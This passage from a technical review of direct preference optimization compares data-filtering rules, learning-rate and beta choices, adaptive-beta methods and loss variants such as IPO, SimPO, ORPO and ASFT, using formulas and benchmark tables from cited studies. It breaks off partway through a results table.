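Removing just the disputed pairs from TuluDPO beat the 170,000-pair mixture on Llama and equalled it on Qwen, although Djuhera and colleagues conclude that no single filter is enough and that the combination matters. This removal accounts for almost half of UltraMix's final gain over TuluDPO on Llama and over a third on Qwen. The same filter did badly in the third row, where it presumably acted on all five datasets together, so its effect depends heavily on the starting pool. The paper does not give the sizes of these ablated mixtures.

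UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models in the five-dataset comparison, but its developers had revised the recipe after seeing scores on the same 14 benchmarks. The first version scored within a point of TuluDPO on every model and below it on both SmolLM models. For six of the models, the ORPO and UltraFeedback scores are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed results, so the ranking of those two datasets given earlier is uncertain for these models. The swap doesn't affect the comparison between UltraMix and TuluDPO.

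### What to compare a filter with

Cutting TuluDPO to 190,000 pairs changes the quality of the data, but it also shortens training from about 2,130 updates to 1,480, given one pass and batches of 128 pairs. OLMo 3 reports that scores can fall when DPO runs too long, so a smaller dataset might help even if the pairs were chosen at random. Training on a random subset of the same size with the same settings would control for this. Djuhera and colleagues did not include this comparison, so their results can't show how much of UltraMix's advantage comes from choosing good pairs.

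Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did include one, and it changes how their results look. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint on them with DPO, and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Pairs in full set | Full set | Random 10% | Smallest implicit margins, 10% |
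|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

Training on a random tenth of the dataset raised the SFT checkpoint's score from 2.57 to within 1.3 points of the full-set score or above it. Choosing the tenth with the selection rule added another 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is small enough that chance differences between runs matter. The full-set and selected columns alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the method finds the valuable tenth of a dataset or that the rest is nearly useless.

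Selection can also favour longer responses. In the pairs that Qi and colleagues selected from Skywork, the chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the whole dataset. To check whether length explained the benefit, they trained reward models on different tenths of Skywork and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The random tenth reached 71.9%, the longest tenth 73.0%, and the selected tenth, which had the smallest implicit margins, 75.9%. Length alone could account for a little over a quarter of the gain. The full dataset still did best, at 78.1%, mostly because of reasoning. It scored 83.5% there, while the selected tenth scored 61.4%, slightly below the random tenth.

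That loss on reasoning shows why the task mix matters as well. A random subset keeps roughly the original mix, while a filter may remove most of the mathematics or most of the short factual questions. A researcher could test whether the filter picks better pairs within each task by drawing a second random subset with the same number of pairs per task as the filtered one. *Less Data, Better Alignment* makes a related check on the range of topics by sorting its data into 200 clusters by meaning. Its filtered set covers 184 clusters and a random set of equal size covers 187, so the filter did not noticeably narrow that range.

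A single random subset can give unusually good or bad results, so *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which selects pairs that reflect the preferences of particular countries, draws three random subsets of matching size and averages their results. Its selection method beat them on average, and removing pairs at random sometimes made the reward models worse. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for online DPO and found random selection hard to beat. The method it tested first picks prompts on which the model is uncertain and then filters by reward margin.

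### Wide margins or narrow ones

Several selection rules favour pairs with wide margins because a narrow margin may reflect noise. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines the reward model's margin with the trained model's implicit margin and ranks a pair lower if either is small. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) supports a similar rule with a theoretical argument that, under its assumptions, DPO converges faster if it samples more pairs with large margins in both reward and model probability. Faster convergence does not necessarily produce a better final model, especially if some labels are wrong.

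SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method from Chengqian Gao and colleagues (not the Gao of the survey cited earlier), also discards difficult pairs. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, it measures difficulty by the DPO loss on pairs held out from training. Qi and colleagues instead describe it as favouring pairs with large margins under the trained model and low uncertainty in the reward model. In their experiments, it never beat a random tenth of the data on length-controlled win rate, but the two descriptions differ enough that Qi and colleagues may not have tested quite the original method.

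Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping narrow margins. The studies are less directly opposed than they sound:

| | Qi and colleagues | *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Djuhera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Implicit, from a separate Llama 3 model | Difference between GPT-4's ratings | Difference between reward-model scores |
| Data | Four datasets | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 |
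| Pairs used | Smallest 10% | 5,000 from each of three margin levels | Largest 40% |
| Model trained | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B SFT and Qwen 2.5 7B SFT |
| Compared with | Random 10% and full set | The other margin levels | Full set |
| Evaluation | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1 judge | 12 benchmarks |
| Result | Narrow margins 0.9–1.3 points better than random | Wider margins better | Wide margins 0.6–0.9 points worse than full set |

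The last comparison is weak evidence against wide margins, because the filtered set had 60% fewer pairs and was not compared with a random subset of the same size. The result given here is the change in the mean of two leaderboard scores. The paper's own averages do not match those scores and show slightly larger losses. A second test by Djuhera and colleagues is even harder to use as evidence, because one of its models has exactly the same scores as the 170,000-pair UltraMix model on all 14 benchmarks.

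The other two studies measure different properties. A small difference in ratings means GPT-4 judged the responses about equally good, while a small implicit margin means a particular model did not learn to separate them, which can happen even when one is clearly better. Such a pair could still have a large difference in ratings, and could be useful because the model has more to learn from it.

Qi and colleagues justify their rule on the grounds that DPO gives more weight to pairs with small implicit margins. But their margins come from a different model that has already finished DPO, whereas the model they then train starts with equal weights on every pair. The argument holds only if the first model's margins predict which pairs will have small margins as the second model trains.

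A margin is negative when the scoring model prefers the rejected response. Qi and colleagues exclude such pairs as undesirable in their argument, but their procedure ranks pairs by signed value, so a margin of −3 comes ahead of one of 0. If the scoring model disagreed with 20% of the labels, the selected tenth would consist entirely of disputed pairs. Their scoring model and FsfairX come from the same project, so the method may well keep many of the pairs that Djuhera and colleagues remove. The two teams' findings conflict here. Both used UltraFeedback and similar starting models, but Djuhera and colleagues compared scores on fixed-answer benchmarks against training on the full set, while Qi and colleagues compared judged chat quality against training on a random tenth. Training the same checkpoint separately on equal numbers of disputed pairs, undisputed pairs and a random mixture would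 show whether both results can hold.

### Using narrow pairs in another way

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses equal-sized subsets, which makes it a fairly clean test of plain DPO. Its narrow-margin pairs did poorly, as did those of Xiao and colleagues, though none of the pairings Xiao and colleagues tried made the model worse than its SFT checkpoint. Such pairs may do poorly because DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar.

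*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also tests a method called MixDPO. It sorts UltraFeedback pairs from the widest rating difference to the narrowest and runs DPO on those that differ by at least 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it ignores the rejected response and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen one. On Llama 3 8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4, compared with 9.4 for DPO on the whole dataset, but on Arena-Hard it scored 16.6 to DPO's 20.4.

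The researchers tuned the learning rate for their own method but used another team's released model as the DPO baseline, so tuning may explain part of the 5-point gain. A better-controlled comparison used the same DPO stage on the wide pairs and varied only what came next. Fine-tuning on the narrow pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than discarding them.

The benefit was sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 1, which moved 18,653 pairs to supervised fine-tuning, reduced the win rate to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5 reduced the win rate to 3.8, about where the model had started. Swapping the narrowest tenth of pairs with the next-narrowest tenth also lowered the result to 8.7, below plain DPO. A team trying this should probably tune the cut-off.

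*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model, training settings and objective as well as on the data. The MixDPO results fit that view, because the same pairs were more useful with supervised fine-tuning than with DPO. Selections may still transfer between models to some extent. When Qi and colleagues used three model families to choose a tenth of Skywork, the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench, well above the model trained on the random tenth.

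## Learning rate, beta and length of training

The experiments in the last three sections mostly kept the training settings fixed while changing the data, often at values another team had chosen for different data. Other experiments vary the settings on the same data.

### What each setting does to an update

The number of updates in a run is the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size, and the learning rate scales each one. Beta is less simple. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The strength of the push on a pair, $\beta(1-p)$ in the earlier worked example, is then

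$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The beta in front scales the whole push, while the one inside $\sigma$ controls how quickly it fades.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) showed the effect of the beta that multiplies the DPO gradient by training with plain gradient descent, which does not rescale updates as AdamW does. In runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%. The model drifted furthest from the reference at a beta of 0.002, where the KL divergence reached 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at a beta of 0.01. At the smallest values of beta the model hardly moved, contrary to the usual account, in which the smallest beta should allow the most drift.

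A simple model explains the peak. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ and solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

if beta is above $2\tau$. Below that, the push is too weak from the start. With $\tau = 0.0006$, roughly the value that fits these runs, the formula gives:

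| Beta | Gap at which training stops |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.0028 | 464 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs, so the formula describes the peak rather than predicting it. Most published betas for standard DPO are between 0.01 and 0.1, which is above the peak, so a lower beta means more drift, as the usual advice says. AdamW also offsets much of the front factor's effect, although the weakening returns when beta is very small.

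With AdamW, the learning rate mostly sets how fast the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, and beta sets how wide it gets before the pair has little effect on training. Developers therefore need to tune them together. If the learning rate is so low that every pair still has nearly its full weight when training ends, lowering beta will change little. At a high learning rate, the gap can widen quickly enough for beta to determine how soon the updates fade.

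The loss is a poor measure of how far models trained at different betas have moved from the reference, because it depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. A gap $\Delta$ of 5 at a beta of 0.1 and a gap of 50 at a beta of 0.01 both give a loss of 0.47, though the second model has moved much further. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference differed several-fold.

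### A grid of settings on eight models

The most thorough evidence on these settings comes from Mahadik and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the example answers for OLMo 3's Instruct model, then ran DPO on about 259,000 of its preference pairs. Each run made one pass over the data in batches of 128, or roughly 2,030 updates. They tested every model with the same nine combinations of three learning rates ($1$, $2$ and $4\times10^{-6}$) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They also tested some extra settings on each Qwen3 model, for a total of 18 at 4B. Three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, received only the nine shared settings.

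Mahadik and colleagues evaluated every model on 11 benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating. Two judge models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, separately scored the same chat responses. The other seven benchmarks, which the team calls static, need no judge and include GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval.

For the Elo rating, a judge compared each model's answers with those of other models from the Chatbot Arena website. A lead of $d$ Elo points corresponds to a modelled chance of winning of

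$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, since 295 Elo points equal a difference of about 1.7 in the scores $r$ used earlier. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the formula gives:

| Comparison | Elo difference | Modelled chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting against worst | 295 | 84.5% |
| DPO against the SFT checkpoint | 176 | 73.3% |
| Worst setting against the SFT checkpoint | −119 | 34% |

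The last row is based on the assumption that the 176-point gain belongs to the best setting. The percentages are calculated from the fitted ratings, not from a direct comparison of two runs.

### Which settings won

To combine benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average setting and then averaged these numbers. The winning learning rate depended heavily on which benchmarks went into the average:

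| Qwen3 size | All 11 benchmarks | Chat | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1.7B | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 4B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 8B | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ |
| 14B | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat. Developers building a chat assistant and a mathematics tutor could therefore run the same search on the same model and reasonably choose different learning rates.

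The best learning rate tended to be lower for larger Qwen3 models, although it rose between 0.6B and 1.7B before falling. This pattern did not hold for Llama, whose 8-billion-parameter model did best overall at $4\times10^{-6}$, four times the best rate for Qwen3 8B.

The winning beta on all 11 benchmarks was 0.01 at every Qwen3 size. That was the lowest value tested, so the optimum may be lower. Several of the winning learning rates were also at the edge of the tested range.

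### Moving settings from one model to another

Mahadik and colleagues measure the cost of a poor choice by its normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

Suppose three settings have average scores of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6. The best has a regret of 0, the worst has 1, and the middle one has $(0.9-0.3)/(0.9+0.6) = 0.4$. Regret shows where a setting falls between the best and the worst, but not how far apart those are, so the worst would have a regret of 1 even if every setting gave almost the same result.

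Of the nine shared settings, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with a beta of 0.01 was best overall for both the 0.6B and 1.7B models. The same setting had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, nearly the worst available, but only 0.29 at 8B. Parameter count therefore gives little indication of whether a setting will transfer, and settings tuned on a small model can do badly on a larger one.

The rankings of all nine settings also tend to reverse between the two smallest models and the three largest. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On the chat benchmarks, it was 0.70 between the two smallest models and 0.48 to 0.82 among the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. With all 11 benchmarks, the reversal remained, but the three largest models mostly stopped agreeing with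 one another. The correlation between the rankings for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B was −0.40.

The weaker correlations should be read with caution because each setting had only one training run, and with nine settings, chance gives a correlation of 0.7 or more in either direction about one time in 20. Some of the regret figures are also inconsistent. The paper lists the same winner on the shared settings for 8B and 14B, but reports a regret at 4B of 0.03 for the 8B winner and 0.25 for the 14B winner. The near-total failure of the small models' setting at 4B is much harder to attribute to these problems, though a second training run would have helped there too.

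### Moving settings from one dataset to another

The team then repeated the nine settings with UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The winners below are for all 11 benchmarks, and the last two columns give the regret from using one dataset's winner on the other.

| Qwen3 size | Winner on OLMo 3 pairs | Winner on UltraFeedback | OLMo 3 to UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback to OLMo 3 |
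|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | $2\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | $1\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | $1\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

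At 8B and 14B, the best setting for each of the two datasets was the worst of the nine for the other. Most of the earlier dataset comparisons used the same settings for every dataset, and those settings may have suited some datasets much better than others.

The reversal may be due partly to the length of training rather than the content of the data. UltraFeedback has far fewer pairs, so one pass over it took about 469 updates instead of 2,030. A higher learning rate can make up for a shorter run, and at 8B and 14B the learning rate times the number of updates is about 0.002 for the best setting on each dataset. Training length could therefore explain much of the difference in learning rate, though it does not obviously explain why the best beta was four times as high. Training on 60,000 of the OLMo 3 pairs with the same nine settings would separate the two explanations. Under either explanation,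 a developer who copies a published learning rate and beta to a dataset of another size faces the same risk.

Two datasets are also too few to show how often such reversals happen. The best UltraFeedback settings all used the highest learning rate in the grid, so an even higher one might have done better.

### Choosing settings without finishing every run

Going by the totals in the paper, a DPO run on the 14-billion-parameter model took about 165 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so a full search of nine runs would take almost 1,500 hours. Developers naturally look for a quicker way to compare settings, and the obvious one is to use validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs held out from training.

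Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss worked badly, with an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on static ones. A random choice would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between best and worst. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst one for chat. Beta's effect on the loss is only part of the problem. Even at a fixed beta, the correlation between validation loss and overall performance across learning rates ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size.

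Validation loss was a better guide to choosing settings in an earlier search by the same team, which allowed betas of up to 1 and used SFT checkpoints trained with a different loss. The setting with the lowest validation loss in that search had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks but 0.39 on chat. Validation loss may help to rule out bad settings across a wide range, or to predict static scores under some recipes, but neither search supports using it alone to tune a chat model.

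The other candidates are the benchmarks themselves and partly finished runs. All figures below are rank correlations between settings. The two benchmark columns are averages over pairs of benchmarks, and the last column compares overall scores after 600 updates (about 30% of training) with final scores.

| Qwen3 size | Among chat benchmarks | Among static benchmarks | Between the two judges | 30% of training and final |
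|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Chat benchmarks agree with each other fairly well, so the choice among them matters less than the choice among static benchmarks. Static benchmarks test skills as different as arithmetic and common sense, and there is no reason to expect one setting to be best for all of them. Agreement among chat benchmarks doesn't mean they are more accurate, because they all use a language model to judge responses, and two judges may share a bias.

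Chat benchmarks can also disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Elo correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three. Mahadik and colleagues suspect that AlpacaEval 2's format is the cause, because the judge gives its verdict as a single token without explaining it, but they did not test this. Many papers on preference learning report AlpacaEval 2 as their main result, so a disagreement this large matters even if it is rare.

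Partly finished runs were the most useful shortcut for choosing settings. At 4B, choosing the leader after 600 updates gave the best final setting, whereas copying the 1.7B model's setting gave almost the worst. On UltraFeedback, chat rankings at about the same stage had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final rankings. But the correlation can fluctuate. It was only 0.08 for the 1.7B model at 20% of training, and the setting that eventually won for Llama 3.2 1B did not take the lead until update 1,400. Dropping the weakest settings early is probably safer than choosing the best one early. These checkpoints also came from full-length runs, in which the learning rate kept falling towards zero until the end. A short run with its own complete schedule might give a different ranking.

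Mahadik and colleagues also simulated automatic search methods, using the finished runs to estimate results for settings between those in the grid. When two parallel workers each had time for eight full runs in a row, methods that used earlier results beat random search by up to 0.16 standard deviations. With an eighth of that time, no method did detectably better than random search. A team that has time for only two or three runs therefore has little to gain from a sophisticated search method.

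### Other evidence on sensitivity

The constants in other losses can matter as much as beta. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* adds a second term to the DPO loss, which trains the implicit margin to match the difference between the two responses' ratings:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \frac{(\text{rating difference} - \beta\Delta)^2}{2V}$$

A smaller $V$ gives the ratings more influence. With beta at 0.1 and the learning rate at $10^{-6}$, the researchers tried five values of $V$ on Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and measured win rates on AlpacaEval:

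| Setting | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 15.1% |
| $V=1$ | 2.4% |
| $V=1/10$ | 17.7% |
| $V=1/50$ | 19.1% |
| $V=1/100$ | 23.5% |
| $V=1/200$ | 19.6% |

Changing one constant, $V$, moved the result from far below the SFT checkpoint to well above it. The standard errors are about 1.4 points for most rows, so the peak at $V = 1/100$ is less certain than the failure at $V = 1$. That failure is surprising because a larger $V$ brings the loss closer to plain DPO. It may have been a single bad run. For a related loss in the same paper, the best constant changed with model size, from 0.1 for the Zephyr checkpoint to 0.005 for a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model.

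Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, saw a similar pattern with plain DPO on Mistral 7B. The model scored fairly well on MT-Bench with a beta of 0.01 but much worse with the other values, some of which put it below the SFT checkpoint. The training curves and validation results looked much alike across the beta values, which is consistent with the Qwen3 experiments, where validation loss was a poor guide to performance.

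However, a low beta can degrade a model's answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to follow different groups' preferences, mostly with a beta of 0.05. In one case the larger model began counting upwards or repeating itself at the end of its answers, so the researchers had to raise beta to 0.2.

Results on narrow tasks vary. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned both settings for paraphrase detection and found only modest differences. The chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response was the wrong one, so the model had little room to drift in style or length. In mathematics, *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that the recommended learning rate for ORPO, $8\times10^{-6}$, made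 models significantly worse. The best ORPO run used a sixteenth of that rate.

### Epochs and batch size

There is less evidence on training length, and much of it comes from developers choosing a checkpoint rather than from controlled experiments. OLMo 3's developers saw performance rise and then decline during training. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the best checkpoint was generally the one after the first epoch, but the researchers chose it by validation loss. One epoch is a reasonable starting point, though published recipes differ. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes two epochs with a beta of 0.5, more than 12 times the highest beta in the grid shared by all the Qwen3 models.

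A larger batch averages out more of the noise in each update but means fewer updates per epoch. One pass over 60,000 pairs takes 1,875 updates with batches of 32, 469 with batches of 128 and 234 with batches of 256. If a developer changes only the batch size, the number of updates changes too, and the old learning rate may no longer be suitable.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends batches of 32 to 128 pairs, warning that smaller batches give noisy updates and larger ones bring diminishing returns. The advice is plausible, and the range includes both the 32 used for Zephyr and the 128 used in the Qwen3 experiments. The guide attributes the range to empirical evidence from DPO implementations but gives no experimental results. A proper test would tune the learning rate separately for each batch size and compare the batch sizes twice, once with the number of epochs fixed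 and once with the number of updates fixed.

### Setting beta automatically

Since the best beta depends on the data, several methods adjust it during training. The case for doing so rests partly on an experiment by the developers of β-DPO, a 2024 method, which Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce:

| Pairs | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.3 | Beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap between the responses | 43% | 37% | 33% |
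| Wide gap between the responses | 7% | 28% | 31% |

A low beta gave the best win rate for pairs with a narrow gap, and a high beta gave a much better one for pairs with a wide gap. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how beta distributes updates across pairs. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the update about seven times stronger on a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 5, and about 500 times weaker on a pair that it already ranks correctly by a margin of 20. Data with wide gaps contain more of both kinds of pair, so a high beta concentrates training on the pairs the model ranks wrongly.

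β-DPO sets one beta for each batch from a running estimate of the implicit margins. According to Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, this makes the result depend on how many pairs each processor handles at once, and it ignores differences between pairs in the same batch. Their own method, ε-DPO, chooses a beta for each pair as follows:

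1. It takes the raw next-token scores of the trained model and the reference model, which DPO has to compute anyway.
2. It estimates what a model trained with a slightly lower beta would predict by moving the trained model's scores a little further from the reference model's. For a slightly higher beta, it moves them a little closer.
3. It compares how strongly the three versions favour the chosen response over the rejected one. If this preference grows steadily as beta falls, the pair gets the lower beta. If it grows steadily as beta rises, the pair gets the higher one. Otherwise beta stays the same.
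4. After the update, the average beta across the batch becomes the starting value for the next batch.

The estimate in the second step is exact only under idealised assumptions about the trained model, but it needs no extra pass through either model.

Other methods adjust a margin instead. Liao and colleagues propose RMiPO, which keeps SimPO's beta fixed and changes its target margin for each pair. It demands a smaller lead when the chosen response is already more closely tied to the prompt than the rejected one, and a larger lead when the two are hard to tell apart. SimPER, a 2025 method, has neither a beta nor a margin. Liao and colleagues compared these methods by training four models on UltraFeedback, with the following length-controlled win rates:

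| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference learning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| β-DPO | 15.7 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| ε-DPO | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

ε-DPO beat DPO by 6 to 9 points on every model, while β-DPO did worse than DPO on one of them. RMiPO builds on SimPO, so SimPO is its natural baseline, and the gain over that was 0.8 to 6 points. MT-Bench hardly separated the methods. Each baseline had a search over its recommended settings, but a finer joint search over learning rate and beta might have raised plain DPO's scores as well.

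Most of these methods also replace one setting with others. ε-DPO needs a starting beta and a step size. RMiPO needs a lower and an upper limit for its margin and, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, a reasonable beta. ξ-DPO combines SimPO's beta and margin into a single target, which the developer sets before training from the distribution of gaps. The target is set at around the 90th to 95th percentile for data with narrow gaps and the 97th or higher for data with wide ones. The new settings may be easier to choose, and Fan and colleagues report that results are stable within the recommended range. But with all of these methods, the developer still has to choose the learning rate, whose best value differed by a factor of 20 across the five Qwen3 models.

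## The choice of loss function

DPO has dozens of published variants, and most of the papers introducing them report an improvement over the original. Studies that train several of them under the same conditions find much smaller and less consistent gains. Some changes to the loss help, but how much often depends on beta, the length of training and what the starting model has already learned.

### What each variant changes

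As before, $\Delta$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which keeps falling as the gap widens, though more and more slowly. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target for the gap instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, which is the gap in the earlier worked example. IPO would therefore leave that gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. If the gap grew beyond 5, IPO would shrink it.

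The other losses here use the average log-probability per token, $\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) compares these averages directly, without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)] - \gamma\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target margin, and the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches zero when the averages differ by $\gamma/\beta$. If $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.5, this happens when a typical token in the chosen response is about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token in the rejected one.

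Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) converts the average into a typical token probability, $p = e^{\ell}$, and compares odds. Write $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the two responses' values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_c - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right)$$

The term $-\log p_c$ is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term. ORPO was meant to replace separate SFT and preference-learning stages with a single stage.

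Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) uses the same odds but scores each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log p_c - \lambda\big[\log p_c + \log(1-p_r)\big]$$

| Loss | Reference model | Divides by length | Target for the gap | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | None | Pairwise |
| IPO | Yes | No | $1/(2\beta)$ | Pairwise |
| SimPO | No | Yes | $\gamma/\beta$ | Pairwise |
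| ORPO | No | Yes | None | Pairwise |
| ASFT | No | Yes | None | Pointwise |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss has one term that raises the chosen response's score and another that lowers the rejected one's, regardless of the difference between them. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

### The same pair under a pairwise and a pointwise loss

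The preference terms in ORPO and ASFT both score responses by log-odds, so comparing them isolates the effect of the ranking type. The table covers cases where the chosen response's log-odds are 2 higher than the rejected one's, but the absolute levels differ. It gives the loss from the preference term alone and the size of that loss's gradient with respect to each response's score, with $\lambda$ set to 1.

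| Token probability, chosen and rejected | Log-odds | ORPO loss | ORPO push on each | ASFT loss | ASFT push up on chosen | ASFT push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 and 0.73 | 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.36 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.27 and 0.05 | −1 and −3 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.36 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

ORPO treats all three cases alike because the chosen response's lead over the rejected one is the same in each. ASFT strongly lowers the rejected response's probability when both responses are probable, and strongly raises the chosen response's probability when both are improbable.

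Some prompts have more predictable answers than others. The tokens in any reasonable reply to a request for a capital city are more probable than those in a reply to a request for a poem. Part of ASFT's training goes toward reducing this difference between prompts, even when the model already ranks the responses correctly.

### Eight losses with tuned settings

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) made one of the earlier comparisons of variants in *Insights into Alignment*. They tested the variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from three kinds of model, and found better mathematical problem-solving but little gain on complex reasoning. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, the study kept beta fixed and left out ORPO and ASFT.

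Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). APO-Zero belongs to the family of losses that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3. They tuned each method separately, searching over at least six betas and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The searches took about 651 GPU-days in total.

ORPO and ASFT needed some changes before the comparison, because their original versions have no separate SFT stage and no beta. To test the effect of the SFT stage, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways:

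| Starting model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
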